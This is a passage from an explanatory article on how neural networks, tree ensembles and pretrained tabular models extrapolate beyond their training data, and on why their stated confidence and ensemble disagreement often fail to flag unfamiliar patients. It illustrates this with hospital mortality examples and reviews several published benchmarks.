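The theorem assumes a ReLU network with two layers (one hidden layer and the output), trained to minimise squared error. It also assumes that the hidden layer is infinitely wide, that the starting weights are random and on a particular scale, and that the training steps are infinitely small. Under these assumptions, the network is equivalent to a kernel method. Its kernel grows as the new case moves outwards, unlike the local kernels of the previous section, which shrink to zero with distance. The network's predictions therefore do not fall back to the mean.

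Real networks have finite width, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, covering more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took 100 predictions along each one outside the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. The R² of this fit measures how straight the predictions are, regardless of whether they are correct. In the tests on simple curved functions, R² was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, though Xu and colleagues write "always" in the main text.

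The networks failed outside the training range when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the features, which has kinks but is straight along every direction from the origin. The tests used at most eight features and no noise. None of the functions came from medicine, but the theorem does not depend on what the features measure.

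Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to fully connected ReLU networks with more than two layers. They also prove that networks that multiply the outputs of their layers follow a polynomial outside the data instead of a line. Such a network can continue a quadratic correctly under the right conditions, but it may also be unstable in the way polynomials are.

### When the records do not cover the sick direction

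Xu and colleagues' second theorem shows that when the true function is linear, whether a network's straight-line continuation is correct depends on the training data. The data have to cover every direction from the origin, which means including patients who deviate from the average in every possible way, even if only slightly. If they do, and the assumptions of the first theorem hold, the network's predictions converge to the true function as the number of cases grows, at any distance from the data.

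In experiments with linear functions, the networks' errors were small when the training data surrounded the origin. They were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one feature constant or restricted some features to positive or negative values. A linear regression doesn't need such full coverage because it has one slope per feature, so data on one side of the average also determine its predictions on the other. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side. If all training values are positive, for instance, the functions x and |x| fit them equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both.

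Suppose the true log-odds of death are linear in lactate and blood pressure, and a ward sends patients to intensive care as soon as they have above-average lactate and below-average pressure. The remaining records still include patients with high lactate and others with low pressure, so a regression can estimate both coefficients and will be right about patients with both problems. But the records include nobody in the direction of high lactate combined with low pressure, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a ReLU network will be right about these patients, even with millions of records.

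A feature that never varies causes a further problem. If the hospital gives noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, only in intensive care, the dose is zero in every ward record. A regression cannot estimate a coefficient for the dose, because the matrix XᵀX has no inverse, and most software will drop the feature or report a problem. A neural network still trains, but training adjusts each weight on an input in proportion to that input's value, so the weights on the dose keep their random starting values unless the developers also shrink all weights during training. Its prediction for the first patient on noradrenaline would then depend partly on random numbers.

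### Units that saturate

Some networks do level off outside the training range. The tanh activation rises from −1 to 1 and the sigmoid from 0 to 1, and both saturate, meaning that they are almost flat when their input is far from zero. For example, a unit that computes tanh(0.5·(x − 2.25)), where x is lactate, outputs 0.70 at a lactate of 4, 0.95 at 6 and 0.99 at 8, and never exceeds 1. A network with a hidden layer of such units therefore has a maximum output, which depends on its output weights.

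Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with a sigmoid network. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in the training range was 9. Unlike a single tree, a saturating network keeps rising for a while beyond the data and can level off well above every training outcome. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true function was itself a tanh and the training range was wide enough, but not for the other functions they tried. A saturating network is therefore a reasonable choice for medical risks only if the risk really levels off.

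A network can behave differently from its individual units. GELU, an activation that many modern language models use, is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other. Yet Rocha and colleagues found that the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks fitted to x² grew without limit on both sides. These networks contained units that faced in both directions. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

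Saturation also affects a type of network that developers use for hourly measurements, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Each of its units has a memory c, which it updates at every time step:

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·g

output(t) = o·tanh(c(t))

Here f, i and o are sigmoids, g is a tanh, and all four depend on the current measurements and the previous outputs. If a lactate of 8 already saturates them, raising it to 16 makes almost no difference. The memory can grow by at most 1 per time step, so it can reflect how long a patient's lactate has been extreme, but hardly how extreme it is. Two patients who differ only in how extreme their lactate is would get nearly the same score, as they would from a tree.

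### Drift towards a constant

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* seems to conflict with *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions*, which reports that the predictions of deep networks tend towards a constant as inputs become less similar to the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe the experiments in detail in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant is often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, that is the overall death rate, which is 3.6% in the lactate example. A network that behaved this way would predict a risk of about 3.6% for the woman with a lactate of 8.

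Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets of images and text, then tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar the inputs were by training a simple model to tell them apart from the training inputs. The better this model told them apart, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant.

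Their explanation is that training adapts the weights of each layer to the patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that the units add, and these constants alone produced a prediction close to the best constant one.

Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding holds in its own setting. They say networks drift to a constant when the inputs are high-dimensional and the network limits its output or rescales the signals between layers, while networks without such limits diverge. But Kang and colleagues also saw the drift in networks whose outputs had no upper limit, and it looked similar with and without rescaling, so these features cannot fully explain the drift.

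How a network extrapolates probably depends largely on the kind of shift. Xu and colleagues tested their networks on larger numbers than those in the training data, and a ReLU network's response grows with the size of its input. In a noisy photograph or a sketch, the pixel values stay within their usual range and only their combination is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size, so it does not cover a patient whose lactate keeps rising.

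One of their exceptions supports this explanation. A network's estimates of people's ages from photographs drifted to the constant when the images were blurred, but rose away from it when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added more of a feature that the network already associated with age. Similarly, a very high lactate is more of something that a risk model already associates with death, so the model will probably continue its last slope. A patient with a hundred ordinary values in an unfamiliar combination is more like a blurred photograph, so the prediction may drift towards the average risk.

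Kang and colleagues did not test tabular data, so this comparison is a conjecture. They also note that their measure is informative only if the familiar and unfamiliar cases have a similar mix of true outcomes. Very sick patients die more often than the patients in the training data, so the condition does not hold for them.

The drift can be safe or dangerous, depending on what the network predicts. Predicting a risk of 3.6% for a dying patient is a dangerous error. Kang and colleagues suggest training the network to predict the reward for each possible action, including abstaining. In their test with ten types of image, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 points, and abstaining earned nothing. The average reward was −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifted to these averages would abstain. Their network abstained more often as the images became noisier,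 whereas an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. A hospital could use the same idea to refer unfamiliar patients to a doctor, if the drift also occurs in patient data.

### Equally accurate networks that disagree

The slope of a network's last piece can depend on very few patients. Suppose we add a unit to the small ReLU network above that raises or lowers the slope by 0.3 above a lactate of 3.9. If the hospital has 7,000 records, this affects only 200 patients and changes their log-odds by at most 0.03. But at a lactate of 8, the log-odds change by 1.23. The predicted risk there goes from 60% to 84% if the slope increases, and to 30% if it decreases. An ordinary test set would show almost no difference between these three networks, and the random starting weights may determine which one a developer gets.

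This is an example of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated with epidemic curves and genetic scores. They also studied it in a model that predicts sudden kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of the network, using five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, including the LSTM. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms.

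The team then altered the test data in two ways that should have had little effect on a model that relied on the patients' physiology. In one version they shifted the time of day of all measurements, and in the other they also removed the blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. In the original records, kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day, but staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and may take extra ones from patients who need closer monitoring. The time and type of a test therefore partly reflect how worried the staff were.

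On the altered data, the 15 networks did worse, and their scores were further apart. The team looked more closely at two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed. One was far more sensitive to the changes than the other, and the two mostly flipped their decisions for different patients or at different times.

These shifts changed how the hospital recorded its patients, not how sick the patients were, so the experiment does not show how much the 15 networks would disagree about someone in septic shock. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a network without the time of day, and it was just as accurate on the ordinary test data, so relying on the time of day had not improved the other networks' test scores.

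## Why stated confidence does not fall outside the data

With most risk models, confidence does not reliably fall as patients become less like the training data, and it often rises. *Confidence* usually means the probability a model gives to the more likely outcome, so a 3% risk of death and a 97% risk both mean a confidence of 97%. If hospital staff refer only low-confidence predictions to a doctor, they may therefore miss patients unlike any in the hospital's records.

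A classifier's confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary, where the model gives both outcomes a probability of 50%. For a logistic regression with log-odds z = w·x + b, a patient's distance from the boundary is |z|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), so it grows with this distance. Neither formula includes the distance to the nearest patient in the training data.

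A patient on the boundary therefore gets a confidence of 50% even if the records include thousands of similar patients, half of whom died. This is *data uncertainty*. Similar patients have different outcomes, and more records will not change that. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) contrasts it with *knowledge uncertainty*, which arises where training cases are sparse or far away. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction needs an estimate of knowledge uncertainty, which a single probability does not provide.

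### From straight log-odds to near-certainty

A ReLU network's log-odds follow a straight line beyond its last kink. The small network from the previous section has log-odds of 0.7x − 5.2 for any lactate x above 3 mmol/L, so each further mmol/L doubles the predicted odds of death.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 4 (end of the training range) | −2.4 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
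| 8 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 12 | 3.2 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 6.0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 99.98% | 99.98% |

Confidence falls to 50% at a lactate of 7.4, where the line happens to cross the boundary, and then rises again. If the hospital referred every patient whose prediction had a confidence below 90%, the woman with a lactate of 8 would see a doctor, but a patient with a lactate of 12 would not. The high confidence at 12 is justified here, because the true risk is above 99.9%. But confidence would be just as high if the true risk levelled off at 8.3% beyond a lactate of 4.

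Confidence does not dip at all when an extreme value moves a patient away from the decision boundary. Suppose, in another invented set of ward records, temperatures run from 36 to 40 °C and fever raises the risk of death. A logistic regression learns the log-odds of death as −3 + 0.8·(T − 37), which gives a risk of 2.2% at 36 °C and 35% at 40 °C. For a patient at 30 °C, who has life-threatening hypothermia, it gives a risk of 0.02%, or 99.98% confidence that he will survive.

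Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks reach near-certainty in almost every direction. Their theorem covers any number of classes. The network calculates a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. (With two classes, this is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores.)

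The proof multiplies all of a case's features x by the same factor α. Once α is large enough, the case stays in one of the network's outermost regions, where the score of class k is α·(v_k·x) + a_k. Here v_k contains the slopes of that score and a_k is a constant. If class m has the largest v_k·x, its probability is

1 / (1 + sum over the other classes k of e^(α·(v_k − v_m)·x + a_k − a_m))

Every (v_k − v_m)·x is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability of class m approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the outermost regions. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak because a normally trained network would almost never violate it.

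They also measured how soon this happens by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on two collections of photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on pictures of house numbers. They then trained networks to be unsure about noise, which raised the factor for digits to about 3 × 10^15 but left it at 9.9 for one of the photograph collections. Such training can delay near-certainty, but the theorem still applies to the trained network.

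Hein and colleagues show that networks built from local kernels, by contrast, assign almost equal probabilities to all classes when a case is far from all the training cases, provided the networks have no baseline term.

### One extreme measurement

Multiplying all features by the same factor is a poor model of illness, since a patient may have one extreme blood value and otherwise ordinary ones. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) therefore examines what happens when a single feature grows and the others stay fixed. The case again ends up in one outermost region. The paper arranges the slopes there in a matrix V, with a row for each class and a column for each feature.

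If V has no zero entries, the probabilities settle at fixed values as the feature grows. If the column for that feature also has no duplicate entries, one class's probability approaches 1. In a model of death or survival, the predicted probability of death approaches 0 or 1 if the slope of the log-odds along the feature is not zero. If the slope is zero, the feature no longer affects the prediction, so the confidence stays the same however extreme the value.

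Zero slopes can occur where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. In a two-dimensional example with synthetic data, Ulmer and Cinà found at least one zero slope at about 6.3% of the points they plotted. Their proof does not cover discrete features, such as a diagnosis code, because these cannot grow without limit.

Both theorems describe what happens as values tend to infinity, but a patient's values have physical limits. A model's confidence within those limits depends on its slopes. The small network reaches 99% confidence at a lactate of 14, which is possible in severe shock. If its slope beyond the training range were half as steep, its confidence at that lactate would still be below 80%.

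### Disagreement between networks

Developers often try to measure knowledge uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a *deep ensemble* as a set of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, whose predictions are averaged. *Monte Carlo dropout* instead gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units each time. With both methods, developers expect the predictions to agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones.

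They can measure the disagreement by the variance of the predicted probabilities. Another measure uses entropy, −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p) for a probability p, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The entropy of the average prediction reflects both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) isolates knowledge uncertainty with the mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

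The three nearly indistinguishable versions of the small ReLU network from the previous section, whose slopes above a lactate of 3.9 are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, make these predictions as an ensemble:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Log-odds | Predicted risks | Standard deviation of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.43, −2.40, −2.37 | 8.1%, 8.3%, 8.5% | 0.2 points |
| 8 | −0.83, 0.40, 1.63 | 30%, 60%, 84% | 22 points |
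| 12 | 0.77, 3.20, 5.63 | 68%, 96%, 99.6% | 14 points |
| 16 | 2.37, 6.00, 9.63 | 91%, 99.8%, 99.99% | 4 points |
| 20 | 3.97, 8.80, 13.63 | 98%, 99.98%, over 99.99% | 0.9 points |

At a lactate of 8, the predicted risks differ enough to warn a doctor. As lactate rises from 8 to 20, the gap between the lowest and highest log-odds grows from 2.5 to 9.7, but the standard deviation of the risks falls from 22 percentage points to less than 1. This happens because the sigmoid converts log-odds of 4 and 14 alike into near-certain death.

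Ulmer and Cinà prove that if every network in an ensemble meets their condition, the variance of the predictions, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information all approach fixed values as one feature grows. The same holds for dropout.

We can calculate these levels for two outcomes. Each network's probability ends at 0 or 1, so its own entropy is zero. If a share q of the networks ends at 1, the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), and the mutual information equals the entropy of q. The ensemble therefore gives a strong warning when its networks split evenly, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and no warning when they all agree. Networks trained on the same records will usually agree on whether an important feature raises or lowers the risk, so the warning is likely to disappear when the extreme value is in a feature that strongly affects the outcome.

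Dropout tends to be weaker than deep ensembles. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, explains that dropout's variations stay close to a single trained network, so the method underestimates knowledge uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The review also reports that dropout generally does worse than deep ensembles when the data change.

Models that predict a quantity, such as length of stay, do not end in a sigmoid, so disagreement between networks can keep growing with distance from the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a study of fluid flow, compares several methods trained on one part of the input space and tested on another. Gaussian process regression estimated its uncertainty best, followed by a deep ensemble. But the ensemble was overconfident at the border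 of the training data, where a hospital would most often need a warning.

### Disagreement between trees

Disagreement between trees stops changing once a patient is past the last threshold in every tree. The three trees from the section on averaging methods predict risks of 6.6%, 7.0% and 7.5% for any lactate above 3.7, so the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.4 percentage points whether the lactate is 3.8 or 80. The average also stays at 7%, which corresponds to 93% confidence that the patient will survive. The same applies to an ensemble of boosted models.

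*Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) concludes that tree methods are poorly suited to measuring knowledge uncertainty because the way trees are built makes them extrapolate poorly. It uses its own forests mainly to estimate data uncertainty.

Making each model larger can weaken the signal further. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compared sets of 10 random forests on a simple regression problem, with 1 to 64 trees in each forest. Larger forests disagreed less, especially at inputs between training points. A large forest averages out the differences between its trees, so all 10 forests make nearly the same prediction, whether or not it is correct.

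### A test on intensive care patients

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tested many of these methods on patient data in *Trust Issues* (2020), before Ulmer and Cinà developed the theory. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. One data set, MIMIC-III, came from a hospital in Boston and had 21,139 stays after selection, with a mortality of 13.2%. The other, eICU, came from many hospitals in the United States and had 38,072 stays, with a mortality of 12.5%.

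The team used 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood pH. For each, they calculated six statistics, including the minimum, maximum and mean, over seven parts of the 48 hours, which gave 588 features. The models included a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, a recalibrated network, a network with dropout and three kinds of ensemble. The team also tried Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each network weight instead of a single value. Nearly all models predicted mortality well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85. Bayes-by-Backprop was much worse, at 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU.

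For comparison, the team added two methods that measure how closely a patient resembles the training data and ignore the outcome. Probabilistic principal component analysis summarises the data using a few directions in which patients vary, then calculates how probable a new patient's values are. An autoencoder compresses a patient's features to a few numbers and rebuilds the features from them, and a large error suggests an unfamiliar patient.

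In the first experiment, the team picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They repeated this with 100 different features for each factor. Then they measured how well each method's uncertainty separated the altered patients from the originals. If the uncertainty were useful, the AUROC would rise towards 1 as the factor increased.

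For most methods, the AUROC instead fell far below 0.5, which means that they usually gave an altered patient *less* uncertainty than an original one. A hospital that referred the patients with the most uncertain predictions to a doctor would therefore have sent mostly unaltered patients, not the ones with corrupted records.

Four methods were exceptions and detected the altered patients. Two of them, the autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, compare patients with the training data, so we would expect them to succeed. The other two were Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble, in which training pulls each network towards its own random set of weights. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that this pull kept the networks different, so that more of them disagreed far from the data. They attribute the success of Bayes-by-Backprop to underfitting, and its poor mortality predictions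 also make it a bad choice.

The experiment is more relevant to recording errors than to illness, because no patient could have a heart rate multiplied by 10,000. A very sick person usually has several moderately extreme values. The result does match the theorem about single features, which describes the same kind of change.

In the second experiment, the team removed one group of real patients from the training data and checked whether the methods flagged that group as unfamiliar. They formed the groups by sex, ethnicity, admission type or diagnosis, such as epilepsy or kidney failure, and MIMIC-III also provided a group of newborns. The methods failed on every group except the newborns, and this time the autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis failed too. Newborns also differed most from the other MIMIC-III patients, differing significantly in about 70% of the features.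 The mortality models were useless for them, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.52.

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. When the team held out women, for example, most of them probably had values similar to those of men in the training data, so there was little to detect. Except for Bayes-by-Backprop, the mortality models still had AUROCs above 0.8 for most held-out groups in MIMIC-III.

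Emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-III are a more worrying case. When the team held them out, the uncertainty methods were barely better than chance at detecting them. Mortality AUROC for this group was 0.71 to 0.75 (again without Bayes-by-Backprop), compared with about 0.85 for ordinary test patients. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a hospital in this position would receive confident but poor predictions and might treat several patients before anybody noticed. Part of the drop may be because these admissions make up about 87% of the data, so holding them out left the models few stays to learn from.

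Finally, the team trained models on either MIMIC-III or eICU and treated the other data set as unfamiliar. The two hardly overlapped when plotted together. The autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis again detected unfamiliar patients best. Several uncertainty methods did fairly well for models trained on MIMIC-III, but not for those trained on eICU. Most of the mortality models were still accurate on the other data set, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.91. A detector could therefore be right to flag all these patients as unfamiliar without the predictions for them being bad.

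### Pretrained tabular models

Since then, developers have begun to use networks such as TabPFN, which learn in advance from millions of synthetic data sets. To make a prediction, TabPFN takes in the training records together with the new patient's record, without adjusting its weights. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, explain that its uncertainty depends closely on the kind of synthetic data its developers chose. In those data, the training records and the new cases come from the same source. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, argue that such models can therefore fail without warning when new cases come from a different population.

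Unlike a ReLU network's confidence, theirs does not always rise with distance from the training data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, analyse a simplified model of this kind of prediction, though their preprint omits the proofs. Far from the training records, the model's confidence returns to the level it would have with no information about the case. TabPFN's results on a gesture data set were consistent with this, with a median confidence of 0.98 for familiar sources of data and 0.51 for new sources that made the same types of gesture.

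TabPFN's median confidence was 0.76 for a type of gesture missing from the training records, higher than for familiar gestures from new sources. A rule based on confidence would therefore have flagged the familiar gestures first. On four of the study's 14 data sets, using TabPFN's confidence to detect the unknown class gave an AUROC below 0.24, far worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

The decline in confidence can also be small. *GOTabPFN* (2026) tested a variant of TabPFN on the Colon data set, where its mean confidence was 0.967 on ordinary cases. It fell only to about 0.81 on random noise and to 0.883 when every feature had the same blank value.

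A model that predicted the average for unfamiliar patients would still be confident when the outcome is rare, such as death. In the lactate example, 3.6% of patients die, so such a model would be 96.4% confident that an unfamiliar patient will survive. This is more confident than the small ReLU network is at a lactate of 4. A confidence threshold would therefore miss patients about whom the model has no information.

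### Why calibration gives no guarantee

A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Developers check this on held-out records, so the result is an average over patients like those in the training data. The straight line in the lactate example is almost perfectly calibrated by this standard, but its prediction at a lactate of 8 is 61 percentage points too low.

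Adding a few very sick patients to the test set would hardly change the average predicted risk. If one patient in 1,000 had a lactate of 8, a 61-point error for that patient would move the average by only 0.06 points. A hospital would have to examine such patients separately and would need many of them to get a reliable estimate.

Recalibration does not remove the saturation either. The common method of temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T that developers choose on held-out data. With T = 2, the small ReLU network reaches 99% confidence at a lactate of 20.6 instead of 14.0. The log-odds still grow without limit, so confidence still approaches 100%, but at higher lactate values. Hein and colleagues likewise note that temperature scaling does not avoid the result of their theorem. In *Trust Issues*, both the ordinary and the recalibrated network failed to detect the altered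 patients.

For a model with two outcomes, temperature scaling cannot make the model's confidence better at detecting unfamiliar patients. It divides every patient's log-odds by the same positive number, which does not change how patients rank by the model's confidence, so the AUROC for detection stays the same.

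## Tests of extrapolation on tabular data

Checks on held-out records reveal little about extrapolation because developers usually choose those records at random. Suppose the hospital in the lactate example trains the model on a random 80% of its 7,000 records and tests it on the other 1,400. The patient with the highest lactate has a 20% chance of being in the test set, and the two highest have a 4% chance of both being there. Over many such splits, an average of only 0.25 patients per test set would have a lactate above the training range, and their values would be barely above it.

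To test extrapolation, the hospital has to hold out the extremes. It could sort its records by lactate, train on the lowest 80% (up to 3.3 mmol/L) and test on the remaining 1,400 patients, of whom about 92 die. A straight line fitted to the lower part predicts about 73 deaths, and a tree whose last leaf starts at 2.8 predicts about 62. The number of deaths typically varies by about 9 by chance, so the hospital would have good reason to doubt the line and even more to doubt the tree. On a random test set, both models would predict the total almost exactly. Holding out the extremes still cannot measure the error at a lactate of 8, because that would require patients at that level whose outcomes are known.

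Developers can also sort by the outcome, such as length of stay, but this is risky when outcomes depend partly on chance. The longest stays include patients who had bad luck, and even a perfect model would predict shorter stays for them. A model that predicts long stays too often would look better than it is on these patients. Forecasters call this the forecaster's dilemma, and Zhang and colleagues had to deal with it when studying record-breaking weather.

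### Tables with an exact rule

TabularMath is a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues made from 114 mathematics problems. A hundred are school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection, and the rest are from AIME, an American competition. For each problem, a language model wrote a program that calculates the answer from the numbers in the problem, so the answers contain no random noise. Running the program with different numbers produced a table of 2,048 rows. To explain the method, they give the example of an item with a price p, a discount d and a tax rate t, where the answer is p(1 − d)(1 + t).

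The main comparison uses 128 rows from each table, 102 for training and 26 for testing. One version splits the rows at random, and the other holds out the rows with the highest answers. In the second version, 96% of the test answers for the school problems are above every training answer, yet 82% of the test rows have every input within its training range. The benchmark therefore mostly tests hidden extrapolation. For example, a high price, a small discount and a high tax rate may each be familiar but together give a larger total than any in the training rows.

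TabPFN v2.5, a version of the pretrained network from the previous section (a *tabular foundation model*), was the strongest of the nine tabular methods. Its median R² fell from 0.999 on the random split to 0.76 with the highest answers held out. Cheng and colleagues also counted how often each method's prediction was exactly right when rounded to the nearest whole number. The table gives results for the school problems.

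| Method | Exact answers, random split | Exact answers, highest held out | Median R², highest held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR (searches for a formula) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Regression with squares and products | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabM (neural network) | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 4.0% | 0.3% | −4.35 |
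| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| Highest training answer for every row | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

TabPFN v2.5 could have a high R² while missing the exact values because R² measures errors relative to the spread of the answers. If a model's predictions are always too high by 1 and the answers have a standard deviation of 20, its R² is 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975, although it never gives a correct answer. An R² of 0.76 corresponds to a typical error of about half a standard deviation. TabPFN v2.5 had an R² above 0.8 on 42 of the 100 school problems, but on 33 of those it got fewer than a fifth of the answers exactly right. A hospital doesn't need a risk estimate that is correct to the last digit, so R² is the more relevant measure for medicine.

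The four tree ensembles got between 0.0% and 0.2% of the answers right. Their median R² was also lower than that of always predicting the highest training answer, as we would expect because trees average past outcomes. But some neural networks did no better. RealMLP's median R² was below XGBoost's, even though a network can predict above its training range.

More rows helped much less with extrapolation than with ordinary prediction. When Cheng and colleagues used all 2,048 rows, TabPFN v2.5 got 62% of the answers right on the random split, but only 8.2% on the split that held out the highest answers. On that second split, its median R² fell to 0.28, while TabM's rose to 0.46.

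The accuracy of the formula-based methods depended heavily on choosing the right formula. Linear regression answered every held-out question correctly in the 14 tables with a linear rule, and almost none in the others. Regression with squares and products was also perfect on the 19 tables with a quadratic rule, but was right only 9% of the time where the rule multiplied or divided powers of the inputs. PySR doesn't need the formula in advance because it searches through combinations of arithmetic operations, and it solved 72 of the 100 problems completely.

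PySR would probably have a much smaller advantage on patient data, because these tables contain no noise and many of their rules consist of operations that PySR tries. The formula-based methods also received only the original inputs, while the tabular methods received an average of 45 columns, including derived columns such as whether a number is odd or even. With 102 training rows, the extra columns may have made the task harder for the tabular methods.

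A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better than any of the tabular methods when given the rows as text. It got 39.2% of the highest answers exactly right, compared with 8.9% for TabPFN v2.5 on the same 87 problems (the other 13 tables were too long for the language model). It answered every question correctly in 32 tables and none in 49. In those 49 its errors were large, with a median R² of −11.1, so a user would have to know which kind of table they had before relying on its answers. The prompt also included each problem's number in a public collection, so the model may have recognised some of the problems.

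The competition problems were hard for every method. With 128 rows, GPT-OSS-120B got 18.2% of the highest answers right, and the best formula-based method got 18.3%. Always predicting the highest training answer was right 10.4% of the time, because some test answers equaled it. No tabular method exceeded 7.7%, even with all the rows.

### Trees and networks on shifted data

An older benchmark, *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023), compared an ordinary neural network with two boosting programs, CatBoost and XGBoost, on three large data sets. In two of them, the models predict a cargo ship's power use, from simulated data in one and real sensor data in the other. In the third, they predict the air temperature at a given place and time, using real measurements. The ordinary test set had conditions like those in training, while the shifted one had different wind speeds or climates. Both test sets came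 from a later period than the training data. The table gives each model's average absolute error on the ordinary test set, then on the shifted one.

| Data | Neural network | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated (kW) | 798 / 1,022 | 912 / 1,168 | 915 / 1,461 |
| Ship power, real (kW) | 619 / 2,253 | 869 / 1,719 | 998 / 2,035 |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.29 / 1.80 | 1.56 / 1.87 | 1.48 / 1.83 |

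Kolesnikov concludes that tree models are not superior on shifted data, and suggests that this may be because they cannot extrapolate. The results support this on two of the data sets. But on the data from real ships, the network had the lowest error in familiar conditions and the highest in new ones. Its error on the shifted data also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 376 kW.

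A network's error also depends on how developers choose its settings. When Kolesnikov chose them using validation data that were also shifted, the network's error on the real ships in new conditions fell to 1,576 kW. This is lower than either tree model's error, but he did not report the trees under the same procedure, so the comparison isn't fair. With settings chosen this way, a network that encodes numbers in a more elaborate way had a lower error than the ordinary one in familiar conditions (879 against 996 kW) but a much higher error in new ones (2,215 against 1,576 kW).

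None of nine training methods designed for shifted data clearly beat ordinary training. Tripling the training data for the real ships reduced the ordinary network's error on shifted data from 1,978 to 1,576 kW, but more data hardly changed the error on shifted data for air temperature. The benchmark also cannot isolate the effect of leaving the training range, because a change of climate or season can alter many things at once.

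### When extrapolation is not the main cause

A model can respond wrongly to a change in one feature even when most cases still resemble its training data. Kasahara, Peters and Xu studied this in *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026), using models that predict a ship's yearly fuel use. They had 2,443 yearly records of dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as grain and ore, and 1,036 of container ships.

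The comparison covered four approaches. An engineering calculation uses fixed values and assumes that engine power rises with the cube of speed. Structural regressions keep the form of this calculation but estimate its coefficients from the data. Machine learning models, including tree ensembles and linear models, do not have to follow the calculation. Hybrids add a machine learning correction to the calculation or to a structural regression.

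After training on data from 2019 and 2020, every fitted model predicted the dry bulk carriers' total fuel use in 2021 to within a few percent. The engineering calculation was 6.5% too high. Kasahara and colleagues also held out a quarter of the ships at a time. When they held out the smallest or largest ships, tree models tended to overestimate fuel use for the smallest and underestimate it for the largest, and the structural regressions did better. When they held out the slowest or fastest dry bulk carriers, models that used the engineering calculation's fixed response to speed were wrong at both ends, while models that estimated the response did considerably better. The fixed response worked well for container ships.

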